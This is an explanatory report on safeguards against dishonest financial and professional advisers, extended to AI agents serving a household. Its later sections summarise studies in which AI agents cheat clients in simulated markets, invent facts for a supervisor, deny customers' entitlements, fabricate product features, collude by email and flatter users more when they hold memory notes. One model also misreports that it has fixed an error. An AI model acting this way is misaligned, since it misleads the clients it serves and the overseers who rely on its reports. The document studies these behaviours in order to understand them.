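The United Kingdom banned investment companies from paying commissions to advisers at the end of 2012, as part of a reform called the Retail Distribution Review. Before then, a typical share fund charged 1.5 percent a year. The fund company kept about half, the adviser received about a third, and an online platform took the rest. Europe Economics' *Retail Distribution Review* (2014), an evaluation for the Financial Conduct Authority, found that advisers sold fewer of the products that had paid high commissions and more that had paid little or nothing. Other changes, such as the growth of online platforms, could explain some of this, but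 not the sudden shift around the date of the ban.

Europe Economics could not tell whether clients paid more or less in total after the reform. Fund charges fell by at least the amount of the old commissions, but the cost of advice appeared to rise. The reform also raised the qualifications that advisers needed, so any improvement in their advice may not have come from the ban alone.

Some of the old incentives survived in other forms. In 2013 the FCA found that many product companies and advisory firms had made agreements that might have the same effect as commissions. Most advisers charged a percentage of the money invested, often only if the client went ahead. This gave them a reason to recommend investing even when the client would be better off keeping the cash.

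The Dutch ban, which also began in 2013, covers mortgages and other complex products. Advisers, brokers and investment firms may receive fees only from their clients, according to *Ban on commissions*, a page by the regulator AFM. DutchNews.nl's *Commission ban cuts financial advice fees* (2015) reported figures from the research firm GfK that put the average cost of mortgage advice at €1,700, compared with about €3,000 in fees and commissions before the ban. Advisers' average hourly fee fell from €122 to €107. Advisers reported a 20 percent drop in income, and 98 percent of them thought the ban unfair. The figures don't show whether clients received the same amount of advice for the lower price.

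The Dutch government commissioned two studies of the ban in 2018. The finance minister then concluded that the ban was effective, according to *Insurance distribution system* by the Dutch Association of Insurers, which had supported the ban.

The main objection is that people with modest savings may not pay an open fee for advice that once seemed free. *Ban on Commission in Financial Services Markets*, from the German think tank cep, argues that both bans made advice harder to get for less wealthy people. BVI's *Effects of inducement bans* (2023) found no financial gain for small investors and estimated that households put €84 less per person into funds each quarter where a ban was in force. BVI represents the German fund industry, which has an interest in the result. Because so few countries have a ban, anything else unusual about them could also distort the comparison.

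Many British adults with money to invest go without advice, but the figures don't establish that the ban is the reason. In the FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020), 54 percent of adults with at least £10,000 to invest had received no formal help with investment decisions in the past year. The average client of an adviser had more than £150,000 under advice. But 67 percent of consumers who hadn't sought full advice said they didn't need it, and the number of adults who received advice had risen from 3.1 million in 2017 to 4.1 million. Europe Economics thought the ban had probably made more people unwilling to pay the true cost of advice, which they had always paid through commission without seeing it.

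Britain's Financial Conduct Authority estimates that about 23 million people lack the financial advice and guidance they need. It is trying to fill the gap with a service that costs less to produce than personal advice. Since 6 April 2026, authorised banks, pension companies and other firms have been able to offer suggestions designed for groups of similar customers.

Neither ban covers ordinary home insurance, so a provider like the household's could take commissions on its renewals in both countries.

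### Theft and concealment

A lawyer who receives the money for a house purchase pays it into a client account, separate from the firm's own. The firm's creditors can't claim it, and anyone who compares the bank balance with what the firm owes its clients can see a shortfall. Investment advisers often don't hold the client's money at all. A separate company, called a custodian, holds the client's assets, carries out the adviser's instructions and sends statements directly to the client.

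Bernard Madoff's fraud shows why the custodian should be independent. His own firm held his clients' assets and wrote their statements. When the scheme collapsed in 2008, those statements listed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist. Statements help only if someone other than the representative produces them. The household has a similar weakness, because the bank that offers the agent also runs the account the agent pays from.

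Outside audits add a check by someone who doesn't work for the representative. Olken (2007) tested whether they deter theft in an experiment with more than 600 Indonesian villages building roads. Some villages were told in advance that government auditors would examine their project, while others had about a 4 percent chance of an audit. Engineers then dug samples from the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. Guaranteeing an audit reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. But project officials in those villages also gave more jobs to their relatives, which is harder for an auditor to object to.

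An audit is much less useful if the auditor depends on the firm it checks. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we don't know how much each contributed. The result is still a good reason to doubt any audit of an AI agent if the provider chooses and pays the auditor.

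Compulsory leave makes an employee stay away from work for a continuous period, often two weeks at banks, while someone else takes over. This can expose fraud because many frauds need daily attention, such as making a fake entry to cover yesterday's missing money. Jérôme Kerviel, whose hidden trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, had taken only four days off the previous year.

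The evidence for compulsory leave is mainly a correlation. In a survey of 2,110 workplace frauds, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (2022) found that losses were about half as large at organisations that used compulsory leave or job rotation. Those organisations may have been more careful in other ways, and the survey covered only frauds that were discovered. Tips exposed 42 percent of them and external audits only 4 percent, although audits may still deter fraud.

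These safeguards work best against missing money. They do little about bad advice, such as the choice of the wrong home policy.

### Familiarity and dependence

An auditor who has checked the same company for many years may become too friendly with its managers or too dependent on its fees. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001 after overstating its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had not corrected the figures and also sold Enron consulting services. Cain notes that by 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, so a strict audit could put their larger source of income at risk. Regulators responded by separating the two businesses and tightening the rules on auditor rotation.

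Rotation means replacing the auditor after a set time. American companies can keep the same audit firm, but the partner in charge must change every five years. The European Union generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change the whole firm after ten years, with some extensions.

Most evidence on the length of audit relationships suggests that newer auditors are not better. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) compared American companies of similar size in the same industries. They found that financial reports were less reliable when the audit firm had served for two or three years than when it had served for four to eight, and they found no decline after nine years or more. The lower reliability in the early years could be partly because companies in trouble may be more likely to change auditors.

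Compulsory rotation largely removes that problem, because the company can't choose the date. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975, and Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found lower earnings quality in the first three years after a change than in later years. A new auditor takes time to learn the business, and the company pays for part of that time.

Changing only the partner seems to work better. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that Chinese auditors made more pre-publication corrections to companies' accounts in a departing partner's last year and in a new partner's first. The new partner brings a fresh view, and the old one probably works more carefully because a colleague will soon see the files. Because the firm stays the same, it also keeps much of its knowledge of the client.

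The household would face the same trade-off. Replacing the agent every three years would make it harder for anyone to exploit what it had learned, but the new agent might not know about the father's heart condition when it bought travel insurance. The lower death rates among Norwegian patients who kept the same doctor suggest that losing such knowledge can do serious harm, although continuity may not have caused the difference.

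A second opinion lets a client check a professional's advice without ending the relationship. In medicine, Van Such and colleagues (2017) studied 286 patients whom primary-care clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic. The final diagnosis differed distinctly from the original in 21 percent of cases and fully confirmed it in only 12 percent. These were difficult cases, and the study measured mistakes rather than dishonesty.

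Second opinions have mixed effects on the first adviser. In Gerlach and Li's laboratory market, second opinions made sellers more honest. But Sah and Loewenstein (2015) found that advisers with a conflict of interest gave worse advice when they knew the client could reject it and ask someone else. Clients also have to be willing to seek a second opinion, which can cost money and offend an adviser they have known for years.

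A client can also leave. American lawyers' rules let clients dismiss a lawyer at any time, with or without a reason, and require the lawyer to hand over the papers the client is entitled to. The handover makes the threat to leave more credible, because the next lawyer doesn't have to start from nothing. There is little direct evidence that these rules make lawyers more honest. The main support comes from theory, such as Xu and colleagues' finding that undertreatment is less common when a new expert can see earlier diagnoses.

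### Repeat offenders

Licensing is meant to keep incompetent and dishonest people out of a profession, and discipline is meant to remove those who get in. A White House report, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), reviewed research on stricter licensing and found better quality in only two of twelve studies, but higher prices in nine of eleven. Most of those studies compared stricter rules with looser ones, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if anyone could practise surgery or hold clients' money.

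Public records help predict misconduct. Dimmock and Gerken (2012) used the forms that American investment firms file with their regulator, which list past violations, conflicts of interest and how the firm is monitored. They estimated that an investor who avoided the riskiest 5 percent of firms would have escaped 29 percent of fraud cases and more than 40 percent of the money lost.

Few clients use such records, though, and the records have not kept offenders out of financial advice. *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru, 2019) reports that 48 percent of American advisers with recent misconduct left their jobs within a year, compared with 19 percent of other advisers, but many of those with misconduct soon found work at another firm.

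Firms also discipline men and women differently. After misconduct, 55 percent of women lost their jobs, compared with 46 percent of men, although the women's misconduct cost their firms less on average. Of those who lost their jobs, half of the men found new ones in the industry, but only a third of the women did. Matvos and Seru found no such gap at firms where women held half of the executive posts. If employers judge misconduct partly by who committed it, an adviser's employment history is a poorer guide to conduct than the original complaints.

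Records can also lose the information that makes them useful. American advisers can ask arbitrators to delete complaints, and Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) found that those who succeeded were 3.3 times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Deletion protects advisers from false accusations, but it evidently also removes many complaints that clients ought to see.

### Ranking the safeguards

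The table ranks the safeguards by how well researchers have tested them, with field experiments first and theory last. A high rank does not mean that a safeguard works. Disclosure, for example, has done badly in most of its many tests.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Field experiments in Indonesia and India | Less missing money; far fewer false reports when the auditor is independent | Paying for auditors; abuse may shift elsewhere |
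| Disclosure | Repeated laboratory experiments and a hospital trial | Often makes advice worse; little effect on patients | Extra pressure on clients to comply |
| Fiduciary duty | Comparison across state borders | Returns about 0.25 points a year higher | Fewer firms |
| Auditor rotation | Company records before and after compulsory changes | Promising for partners, poor at first for whole firms | Lost knowledge of the client |
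| Commission bans | Sales and prices before and after | Less biased choice of products; unclear total cost | Possibly less advice for people with modest savings |
| Public records and discipline | Records of firms and advisers | Good at predicting misconduct, weak at stopping it | Harm from false complaints |
| Second opinions | Laboratory experiments and a small medical study | Catch mistakes; mixed effect on honesty | Fees, delay and awkwardness |
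| Licensing | Comparisons of stricter and looser rules | Usually no measurable gain in quality | Higher prices |
| Client accounts, custody, statements and leave | Case histories and a survey of known frauds | Smaller losses where firms require leave | Administration |
| Right to leave with the file | Mainly theory | Probably makes the threat to leave stronger | Copying and transferring records |

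Separate custody ranks low on evidence mainly because no regulator would remove it from randomly chosen clients to measure the losses. It needs less evidence than most of the other safeguards, since an adviser who can't reach the money will find it much harder to steal. Rules about advice need more evidence, because the coin and house experiments showed that a sensible rule can make advisers behave worse.

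## Simulations: do repeated dealings make AI agents honest?

Researchers have simulated repeated dealings by having AI agents take the role of both parties. The points these agents earn are only numbers in a prompt, so the results show how models behave, but not what a provider would do to keep a household's subscription.

### An expert market run by GPT-5.1

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, rebuilt Dulleck and colleagues' credence goods market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in every role. Four experts competed for four clients over 16 rounds. As in the human experiment, a cure was worth 10 points, the cheap and expensive treatments cost the expert 2 and 6, and a client who stayed out of the market received 1.6. The main change was that experts who attracted no clients earned nothing, whereas human sellers in that position received 1.6 points.

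Each agent first read the rules, which avoided moral language and called the experts "Player A" and the clients "Player B". After every round, each agent learned its own earnings and kept a record of them. Experts kept the same label throughout in the identifiable version, but their labels changed at random in the anonymous version.

Erlei and Meub also varied the experts' objective by changing a sentence in the prompt. Default experts had no stated objective. Selfish experts were told to maximise their own payoff, fairness experts to care only about fairness between themselves and the client, and joint-payoff experts to maximise the two sides' combined payoff. Each combination ran in 15 separate markets.

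When the agents met only once, most of these markets collapsed. Default experts charged an average of 5 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, and always planned to give the cheap treatment and bill for the expensive one. A client who accepted would have lost 3 points on average, and none accepted. Only the joint-payoff experts, whose prices were very low, attracted clients. A liability rule that forced experts to cure every problem brought all the clients into the market.

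Repetition also brought most clients into the market, because experts cut their prices over the first few rounds, but it didn't stop the cheating. The table compares the 16-round AI markets with the human markets where buyers could choose among sellers.

| Experts | Undertreatment, anonymous | Undertreatment, identifiable | Clients' average points, anonymous | Clients' average points, identifiable |
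|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human students | 73% | 64% | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| AI, default | 99.8% | 87% | 1.61 | 2.87 |
| AI, selfish | 100% | 100% | 2.50 | 0.87 |
| AI, fairness | 2% | 5% | 5.55 | 4.42 |
| AI, joint payoff | 6% | 3% | 6.23 | 6.42 |

When the four clients could identify individual experts, their total earnings over 16 rounds rose from 103 to 184 points with default experts but fell from 160 to 55 with selfish ones. Four clients who never hired anyone would have earned 102.

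A one-sentence instruction affected honesty much more than 16 rounds of dealings did. Experts instructed to pursue fairness or the joint payoff rarely undertreated anyone, though the fairness experts gave the expensive treatment to about a quarter of clients with minor problems. The joint-payoff experts charged so little that they lost about a point a round. A household would benefit from an agent with such instructions, but the provider writes them, and no provider could afford to charge such low prices for long.

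### Clients that shopped on price

Erlei and Meub attribute the persistent cheating to the AI clients, which chose experts by price and ignored the experts' incentives. The clearest example comes from single-round markets in which experts had to bill honestly for the treatment they gave. Default experts charged 4 points for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. They made 2 points on the first and 1 on the second, so they had a reason to undertreat. Every client hired them, although a client could expect to earn only 1 point. Selfish experts charged 5 and 9 points and made 3 on either treatment, so they had no reason to cheat, but no client hired them.

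Clients in the repeated markets could tell from their earnings when a treatment had failed. If the experts were identifiable, a client could have avoided the one responsible, but clients kept hiring cheap experts who had failed them. Cheating therefore risked little future business, and everyone knew the game ended after round 16.

This explains why experts kept cheating, but not why identification helped one group of clients and hurt another. Selfish experts undertreated every serious problem and charged clients about 4 points in both the anonymous and the identifiable markets. Their clients' earnings therefore depended mostly on how many of them had minor problems. The published averages imply that about 69 percent of the problems selfish experts treated were minor in the anonymous markets and about 48 percent in the identifiable ones, although the design called for half. In the default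 markets, the shares were about 63 percent when experts were anonymous and 73 percent when they were identifiable.

If half of the problems had been minor throughout, the same prices, trading rates and undertreatment rates would have given the clients of selfish experts about 79 points without identification and 67 with it. The clients of default experts would have earned about 41 without it and 71 with it. Identification would still have helped the second group, but by much less than in the published figures, and the large loss in the first group would almost disappear. All four totals are below the 102 points that clients could have earned by staying out. Independent draws would hardly ever produce a share as high as 69 percent, so the markets may have reused the same sequences of problems. If they did, the 15 markets provide less evidence than 15 independent ones would.

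The human sellers varied much more than the AI experts. About a quarter of the sellers in Dulleck and colleagues' basic market gave the right treatment every time, while GPT-5.1 experts given the same objective either nearly all cheated or nearly all behaved well. The AI clients also tended to choose the cheapest expert, so an expert with any business typically served about three of the four clients, compared with 1.5 in the human markets. In markets with honest billing and identifiable, competing sellers, default GPT-5.1 experts undertreated 99 percent of serious problems, compared with 36 percent for the human sellers.

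A designer can build a client that counts past failures against a seller. Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, simulated shoppers whose AI agents asked several competing platforms for a recommendation and ranked the answers. A third of the platforms exaggerated, using confident, one-sided descriptions that played down a product's limitations. These platforms won 73 to 78 percent of the top places. When the shopper's agent kept a record of whether each platform's earlier claims matched the shopper's later review, they won only 36 to 41 percent, not much more than their one-third share of the platforms. Shoppers also became more likely to buy a product that suited them.

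Hong and colleagues fixed each platform's style in advance, so the experiment can't show whether losing the top places would have made the exaggerators more honest. The record also depends on reviews written soon after a purchase, so it would work better for the household's hotel bookings than for its flood insurance.

Human clients may respond differently from GPT-5.1. Erlei and Meub describe an earlier experiment by Erlei in which people trusted AI experts less than human ones if they couldn't see the AI's objective. When they could see it, human experts who cared about their clients won business from selfish rivals by handing their decisions to an AI. But the clients dealt with each expert only once.

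### Fourteen tasks for one supervisor

*LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied a single working relationship in which the client reads the work and complains about it. An AI agent advised a start-up and completed 14 linked tasks, from analysing the market to planning a product launch. A second agent, running on GPT-5-mini, supervised it, allowing up to three attempts per task and giving feedback on each. The supervisor also kept scores from −1 to 1 for its trust, satisfaction and comfort with the collaboration.

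Xu and colleagues added an unexpected event to about half of the tasks, at one of four levels of pressure. At the lowest level, part of a survey might go missing, and at the highest, all of the research results might be lost. After the last task, a third AI agent, running on GPT-5, read the whole history and flagged the interactions it judged deceptive. The researchers ran each of 11 models 20 times, with the same events for every model.

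The auditor flagged deception in 21 percent of interactions for the most honest model, Claude Sonnet 4, and 79 percent for the least honest, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Most of the deception was invented facts; omission and evasion were less common. In a second set of tasks, about organising a student hackathon, the three models tested had higher rates, from 56 to 89 percent.

Xu and colleagues tested two models under different levels of pressure. DeepSeek V3.1's deception rate rose from 21 percent at the lowest level to 48 percent at the highest. GPT-4o's rate rose from 46 to 65 percent over the first three levels, then dropped to 51 percent at the highest. At that level, GPT-4o tended to respond to the event with a statement about risk or reliability, and it deceived less when it did. GPT-4o's rise and fall could both be due to chance, since its standard errors range from 8 to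 15 percentage points, but the increase for DeepSeek V3.1 is clearer.

The researchers also had the auditor judge only the step that followed each event, to find out what a supervisor would miss by checking each piece of work separately. Across the four models they compared, the deception rate the auditor found was an average of 7.1 percentage points higher when it read the whole history. The difference was 12.6 points for GPT-4o and 2.4 for DeepSeek V3.1. Some of the extra cases were omissions or false statements that came several steps after the event. The parents, who see one renewal at a time, have about as much information as the auditor had when it saw a single step. But an auditor that reads more text may also raise more false alarms, and the comparison doesn't show how many of the extra cases were real.

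Xu and colleagues describe a "chain of deception", in which an agent drifts away from its instructions in small steps and, if nobody corrects it, eventually invents information. In their example, Alibaba's Qwen3 model cited files from earlier tasks without saying where they came from. The supervisor didn't treat this as deception and praised the work. In the next task, the model claimed that 33 percent of lost customers had left for a particular reason and cited a file that didn't contain the figure.

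In another case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to say which round an older file came from. The model replied that it had "internalized the requirements" and then repeated the mistake. Such a reply could mislead a client more than the mistake itself, because a client who believes it may stop checking. These are individual cases, and Xu and colleagues don't report how common chains were. The first example also doesn't show that the supervisor's praise caused the invented figure.

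Models that deceived more generally earned less trust. DeepSeek V3's March version ended with an average trust score of −0.90, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which deceived in 25 percent of interactions, scored 0.46. The researchers partly built in this link by telling the supervisor to lower its trust when it noticed deception. But there were exceptions. OpenAI's o3 deceived in 41 percent of interactions, about twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4, yet scored 0.30 for trust compared with Claude's 0.09. A client choosing between the two by trust score would have picked the more deceptive model.

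Models that needed more attempts to satisfy the supervisor also deceived more (r = 0.72). A weaker model may run out of honest ways to meet a demand, or longer conversations may give it more opportunities to deceive. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also had no version in which each task went to a new supervisor, so it can't show whether the continuing relationship made the agents more or less honest.

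The agent also lost no work by being dishonest, since it received all 14 tasks however little the supervisor trusted it. The supervisor objected to deception but had no way to leave. The clients in Erlei and Meub's study could leave, but they rarely punished cheating. Neither study therefore tests whether the threat of losing a client who notices dishonesty makes an agent more honest.

The deception rates depend on how an AI auditor judged intent. Three human experts labelled 155 interactions, and their agreement with the auditor was 0.73, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The auditor was probably a little too strict. In a separate review of 16 interactions, the only disagreement was over a target that the agent had proposed itself, which the auditor treated as an invented fact. The auditor's rules also count it as deception when an agent presents outside information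 as the company's own, though a client might regard that as careless sourcing.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses a stricter test, with 112 customer-service cases in which the company would gain if the agent denied customers something they were entitled to. Before each conversation, a neutral question establishes that the agent knows about the entitlement, so a later denial is much harder to excuse as ignorance. Across 18 models, the amount of lying varied greatly between model families, and further training towards honesty reduced it. Each case is one conversation of several rounds, so the test doesn't cover a relationship that lasts for months.

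### When dishonesty costs an agent business

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that threat, using a simulated marketplace where AI sellers wrote listings for real products over six rounds. Customer complaints lowered a seller's star rating, and a lower rating reduced its sales. The simulation assumed that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully, so the rating system penalized highly rated sellers more heavily for complaints.

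Losing sales hardly changed the sellers' behaviour. They kept inventing product features until the researchers added a short instruction, shown after a seller's rating dropped, to reconsider anything that might have caused the loss. The instruction did not mention honesty, but when it stayed in the seller's memory, the share of added features that were invented fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. When it did not stay in memory, sellers started inventing features again once their ratings recovered. When the prompt explained the rating system, sellers wrote about correcting themselves, but about half of the features they added were still false.

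Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest. Their tests also allow a simpler explanation, because a version of the note that appeared in every round made sellers honest even when lying carried no penalty. The note itself may have caused most of the change, with the falling rating only determining when it appeared. Either way, a provider can't assume that its model will respond to lost business unless the provider connects that loss to the model's instructions or training. The provider also needs complaints to start that process.

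The effect of repetition varies by model and game. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put groups of five AI agents through ten rounds of six games. Each agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted. In one game, diners split a bill equally, so each could gain by ordering the expensive dish. All the Claude Opus 4.6 agents broke their word in the first round, but only 6 percent did so in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12 and 28 percent. GPT-5.2 agents broke theirs 90 to 100 percent of the time throughout.

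In a game where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice, GPT-5.2's rate of broken promises rose from 10 percent to more than 30 percent. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to leave the sacrifice to others. But some broken promises helped everyone. In another game, Llama 4 Maverick agents usually announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left all five better off. The players in these games were equals, whereas a representative knows things that its client doesn't.

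Bad conduct can also spread between agents that deal with each other repeatedly. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Nobody had told the agents to deceive, but 12.6 percent of the emails contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. The odds of sending such an email were 1.65 times as high for agents replying to one, and 1.58 times as high for agents low on stock. More capable models were not noticeably worse. The study can't show that one bad email caused the next, and the agents were writing to rivals, not clients. Still, the household's agent may deal with the same insurer's agent every year, and it could behave worse if that agent lies to it.

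### How far the results carry

Newer models have replaced GPT-5.1 and all 11 models in LH-Deception, so the exact cheating rates are probably out of date. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) tests newer models in contract games, but each pair of agents plays only once, and the paper leaves repeated relationships and reputation for later work.

AI clients are also poor stand-ins for people. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car-rental market with AI renters and six AI sellers that adjusted their prices and fees over 24 periods. The renters opened the small print on 82.5 percent of days, while field studies have found that only 0.1 to 1 percent of real shoppers open it. Yet the AI renters cancelled an unwanted extra in time on only 36 percent of rentals. Real customers would probably miss more of the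 hidden terms, so a simulation like this may underestimate how much a seller could hide from them.

In the same study, the sellers' behavior depended heavily on which model ran them. In the original markets, sellers charged no extra fees in about 19 percent of cases once half of the renters had assistants. Huang and Xiao then changed only the sellers' model, keeping the same renters, assistants and random draws, and the figure rose to 87 percent. Replacing the model could therefore suddenly change how a provider's agent treats the household, even if the provider's incentives stay the same.

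## Tests: does an AI agent flatter more as it learns about its client?

An agent that serves the same household for years keeps notes about it. Researchers test whether such notes make a model more sycophantic by asking it the same question with and without them. In most of these tests, the notes increase flattery. The increase ranges from almost nothing to about 45 percentage points, depending on the model, what the notes contain and how the software presents them.

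### How training rewards agreement

Training on people's ratings can teach a model to agree with users, even if nobody intends it. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers adjust the main model so its answers score highly on the reward model.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, credit early work by Sharma and colleagues (2024) with showing that sycophancy was common in five AI assistants and that human ratings might encourage it. Ratings from a provider's own users could make the problem worse, because users would be rating answers that flatter them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, warn of a feedback loop in which users prefer flattery and developers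 train on that preference. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it was too flattering.

More recent evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is fairly weak. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta scored how far each answer in three large collections of human ratings supported or challenged the user. The two answers raters were comparing were usually equally agreeable. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59 percent of the time in two of the collections and 52 percent in the third.

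Agreement was also often the right response, since many users had said something true. The collections differed most when users made unjustified claims about moral or personal matters. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. The margin was 3 points in a collection that used paid crowdworkers. In another, which used people recruited from five countries to represent diverse values, the less agreeable answer won slightly more often. If the parents rated their own agent, they would be in much the same position as the Chatbot Arena voters.

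Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, so they can't say how much flattery a 59 percent preference would produce. They ran a training experiment with an AI judge instead of human raters. They searched 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude Opus write grading rules for each. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

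The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with grading rules that stressed one of the values and others with rules that stressed its opposite. They measured how often the model showed inappropriate agreement, or endorsed a claim it should have corrected or qualified. After 1,000 training steps, the rate was 39.9 percent in the first group and 36.9 percent in the second. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points near the start. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that training with well-meant grading rules can increase flattery, but not that it usually does.

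### False claims, quarrels and opinions

Flattery takes several forms, and a model prone to one may resist another. The agent might agree with the father when he wrongly believes that the home policy covers flooding. If he describes a quarrel with a neighbour over a fence, it might take his side without considering the neighbour's. It might also explain a proposed flood-defence tax in the terms his political party would use, without saying that he is right.

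Models often take the user's side even when they have no other information about him. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average. The forum's readers could be mistaken, and they had only the writer's account, but so did the models.

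Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether models flatter a user more when they have a history with that user. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten disputes adapted from the same forum. Each model answered with no history, with a student's full chat history, or with a short memory profile extracted from that history. An answer counted as flattery only if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

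| Model | Flattery with no history | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no clear change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

For three of the five models, a short profile did much more harm than the full history it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Llama's result is also less reliable than the others, because the researchers had to discard the 38 percent of full histories that it answered with nonsense.

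Political opinions followed a different pattern. The students rated how closely explanations of ten American policy issues matched their own views, without knowing which explanations drew on their history. Overall, having the history made no clear difference for either of the two models tested. But when a model could infer a student's views accurately, its explanations matched those views more closely than when it couldn't infer them at all, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Mirroring therefore seems to require accurate knowledge of the client's views, which five years of messages would probably supply.

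### Knowledge of the client, or just more text?

A model may not need to know much about users to side with them. When Jain and colleagues replaced the students' histories with unrelated chats of the same length, flattery still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. In the two models where they checked, flattery was not clearly linked to how well the model had understood the student's personality. Some models may become more agreeable just because a conversation gets longer.

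Bhattacharjee and colleagues reached a different conclusion after testing 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to elicit inappropriate agreement with a particular fictional user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 7.0 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.5 points.

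Differences in design may explain much of the disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message to suit its user, so the matching profile often supported the claim that the model should have questioned. The students' histories, by contrast, were unrelated to the forum disputes. Knowing that the mother likes her current insurer may therefore have little effect on the agent's advice about a fence, but a considerable effect on its advice about her next insurance renewal.

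The right profile also added less when 32,000 tokens of conversation (a token is a word or part of one) separated it from the message. The effect varied by model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so a provider's choice of model could matter more than whether it keeps a profile.

The models also agreed inappropriately more often when a message suggested that the user wouldn't welcome disagreement. Even without a profile, the average rate was 34 percent for these messages and 14 percent for messages suggesting that the user would welcome it. The household's agent has seen the parents react to bad news for five years. If they have usually reacted badly, it may agree with them when they most need correcting.

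*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher failure rates. The researchers gave 18 models a list of stored facts and opinions about a user, followed by a question that called for an objective answer. The median model failed about 97 percent of the 200 flattery items, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed 59 percent. But the researchers had used an automated search to find items that made models fail, and they counted an item as failed if any one of three answers was flattering. If the three answers were independent, a model that flattered 70 percent of the time would fail 97 percent of the items. Failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the stored information, which shows that stored opinions can sway nearly every model, but the benchmark doesn't show how often this would happen to an ordinary client.

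### Why notes can do more harm than a transcript

Suppose the mother says in March that the home policy covers flooding, and the agent replies that it excludes water from the river. A full transcript contains both remarks, but a memory system that records only what the client says might store "Client believes the home policy covers flooding" and discard the correction. When the policy comes up for renewal the next year, the model's input includes her mistake as something worth remembering.

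*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 598 questions on science, medicine and morality. For each question, the researchers generated a short conversation in which a simulated user expressed a mistaken belief that pointed to a wrong answer. The model answered the question with no history, with the full conversation, or with notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. The researchers then counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly with no history.

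On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 6 percent of the time with the full conversation and 18, 34 or 41 percent of the time with notes, depending on the memory system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1.6 percent with the conversation to 40.2 percent with notes from the memory system Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2 rose from 1 percent to 3 to 4 percent. A model can probably detect a factual error more confidently than a bad moral principle. Whether a family needs flood cover is partly a matter of judgement, so the household's agent could switch more often than the science results suggest.

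Several further tests support the idea that flattery increases because the assistant's corrections are missing from the notes. Mem0 kept an average of only 1.3 notes per moral conversation. When the simulated assistant criticised the user's mistake instead of supporting it, flattery with Mem0 fell only from 44 to 42 percent, apparently because the criticism never reached the notes. With Zep, which keeps more of the assistant's side of the conversation, it fell from 25 to 16 percent. When the user admitted the mistake, flattery with Mem0 dropped to 7 percent.

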